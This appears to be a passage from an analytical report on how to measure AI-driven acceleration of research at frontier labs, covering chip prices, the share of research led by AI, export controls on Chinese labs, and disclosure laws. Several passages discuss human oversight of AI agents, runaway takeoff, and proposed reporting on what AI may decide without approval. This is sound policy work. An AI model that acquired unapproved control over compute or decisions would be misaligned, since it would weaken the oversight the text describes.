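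Accounting rules could distort this signal. According to figures from Anthropic that Pistillo and colleagues cite, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. Running these agents uses chips the same way answering customers' questions does, so a lab that classed all such use as "inference" would understate its research. A rising research share could also mean only that the lab was preparing a large training run or losing customers.

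Todd suggests watching chip rental prices, which are public. If AI workers became nearly as useful as people, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run them. When he wrote, an H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour. He thought one could run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, while typical American office workers earn about $50 an hour each. Rental prices normally fall by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months.

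The rental price of chips also depends on other conditions in the chip market. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited an index showing that the price of Nvidia's newer B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones at the time, so the fall is not evidence that AI had become less useful for research.

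### Research done by AI, judged by results

Labs usually report how much work AI does. Anthropic uses a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 days of work for each day worked by a human researcher.

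These figures grew a lot in 2026, but they don't measure how much better the resulting models are. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such measures favour quantity over quality and are reaching their limits. AI already writes over 90% of the code at Anthropic, so that share can barely rise further, regardless of how fast AI progresses.

A better measure would start with a finished model. The lab would list the changes that made it better than the previous one, test how much each contributed, and calculate how much of the total gain came from projects that AI led. If AI led 26% of projects but these produced only 5% of the gain, it was mostly doing minor work. The lab may give AI the easy projects, so it would have to account for this. It could give AI-led and human-led teams similar problems and equal compute, much as METR's pilot gave people with different models the same task.

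This signal is the most likely to distinguish weak feedback from a late threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise research input by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself, and that Anthropic's average was about 9%. If Anthropic's figure stays near 9% or falls as models improve, weak feedback becomes more likely. If it rises towards 15%, a late threshold becomes more likely, because the lab would seem to be approaching the point at which strong feedback begins.

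The warning could still be short, because most of the speedup comes from automating the last few steps. By Amdahl's law, if human steps take 10% of a project's original time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes ten times as fast. Cutting the human steps to 5% makes it twenty times as fast. Anthropic has reported that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person, so removing the wait alone could make a session five times as fast.

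People still choose the overall direction of research and make the major decisions about training and release. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies expect to hand all of this to AI between 2027 and 2028. If a lab does so and its results improve only slightly, that will be good evidence for weak feedback. If its results improve dramatically, the late-threshold theorists will have been right, and the most important question will quickly become whether rivals can follow.

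### What happens when followers lose access

Distillation and remote use of American chips may have kept Chinese labs close to the frontier. American companies have now made distillation harder, and the US government has restricted remote use of the chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as tactics that the labs had long relied on and that are now under attack. This is a natural experiment, a change that nobody designed as a test but that can reveal a cause. Because both tactics are being restricted at once, though, it will be hard to separate their effects.

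The chip rule closes a gap in earlier controls, which let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips that it knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The bureau decides each application individually. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s by Nvidia's specifications, far fewer than a leading model needs. Networked data centres count as a single data centre.

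The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more in the worst case, where it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because defences against distillation had improved. The chip rule could push the launch into 2027. All of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies.

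Longer gaps between releases can make a lab look slower than it is. If a lab goes from releasing a model every six months to every 12, the average age of its newest public model rises from three months to six. Its public lag would therefore grow by three months on average even if its research continued at the old pace. Comparing labs on the days they release new models avoids this problem.

Losing chips and losing a teacher model can have the same effect on a lab's scores. Suppose a lab is seven months behind the frontier, and both have been gaining 15 points a year. Suppose also, as in Gan's model, that a lab's speed doubles when its research compute quadruples.

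| What the lab loses | Its new pace, points a year | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 9 points |
| American outputs that supplied 30% of its progress | 10.5 | 11 points |
| Half its compute | 10.6 | 11 points |
| Both | 7.4 | 12.5 points |

An 11-point gap could therefore come from losing chips or from losing the ability to distill the leader's model. If losing chips caused it, the lab might be able to do its own research once it had enough of them. If losing distillation caused it, the lab had been staying close by copying, and its position was little evidence of how fast the leader was moving. A lab also needs compute to train on another model's outputs, so losing chips reduces what it can copy even if the outputs are still available.

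The dates help a little, because Anthropic reported stronger defences in October, while many Chinese companies can keep their rented chips until February. If a lab's progress slows in models it finishes before February, lost outputs are a more likely cause than lost chips. Z.ai's delay fits this, but a model with about 3 trillion parameters could be late for many ordinary reasons.

Comparing companies would help more. ByteDance has reportedly banned distillation since 2023, so a slowdown there after February would suggest that the cause was chips rather than the loss of distillation. A developer outside China that had trained on American models' outputs would lose the outputs but keep its chips. If that developer slowed sharply and ByteDance didn't, that would be strong evidence that followers depend on the leaders, although differences in money would still make the comparison less clear.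 Licences could provide more comparisons if some companies get them and others don't, though officials won't grant them at random.

Evasion could hide either effect. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports an American official's allegation that Moonshot built Kimi K3 using banned Nvidia chips as well as distillation. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the allegation. Labs can also adapt legally. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said its new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, a lab can make up part of its loss by working harder on efficient software, and the gap will understate how much the lab had depended on what it lost.

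A future runaway would be more plausible if these followers depend heavily on the leader's models, because the leader could leave them behind by withholding those models, while a shared acceleration would be more plausible if the followers are largely independent. Neither result would show whether feedback at the leading labs is strong, or apply directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their chips and don't seem to rely on each other's outputs.

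### What companies must disclose, and what they volunteer

The law requires developers to disclose few of these signals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, issue a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those summaries could reveal a dangerous internal model months before its release, but they go to officials and don't have to include a score.

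New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An incident report might reveal that an internal model exists, as several did in 2026, but it wouldn't show how fast the lab was improving.

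The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice have also promised to send the EU's AI Office safety reports on their models. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far it applies to models that a lab keeps to itself.

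Disclosures required by securities law have arguably revealed more about acceleration than any of these. Anthropic told investors in its first filing that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected next. Denain and Wu got their evidence on research compute from Chinese listings. But companies write such filings to warn investors about risks, so they rarely use measures that let readers compare labs.

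Anthropic has volunteered some of the missing figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The company expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together, as its chief executive has urged. A fall in research compute could then reflect that agreement rather than a weaker feedback loop.

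Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a common reporting standard. Labs would report how autonomously AI works on each type of research task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. They would also report how much compute AI agents can allocate to experiments without human approval, and which decisions only people may make. Independent assessors would check the answers. The paper argues that voluntary access probably won't be enough in the long run, citing the redactions and the dropped compute check in METR's assessment.

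The proposal is mainly meant to keep people in control of AI, so it leaves out some of the measurements that matter most for takeoff. It would show who does the research but not how much the models improve as a result, and it wouldn't compare internal models across labs. An assessor with access to several labs could make that comparison by running each lab's best internal model on the same private tests every six months and publishing only the differences between their scores. Labs may agree to this, since METR was allowed to publish an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration while Anthropic withheld the methods behind it.
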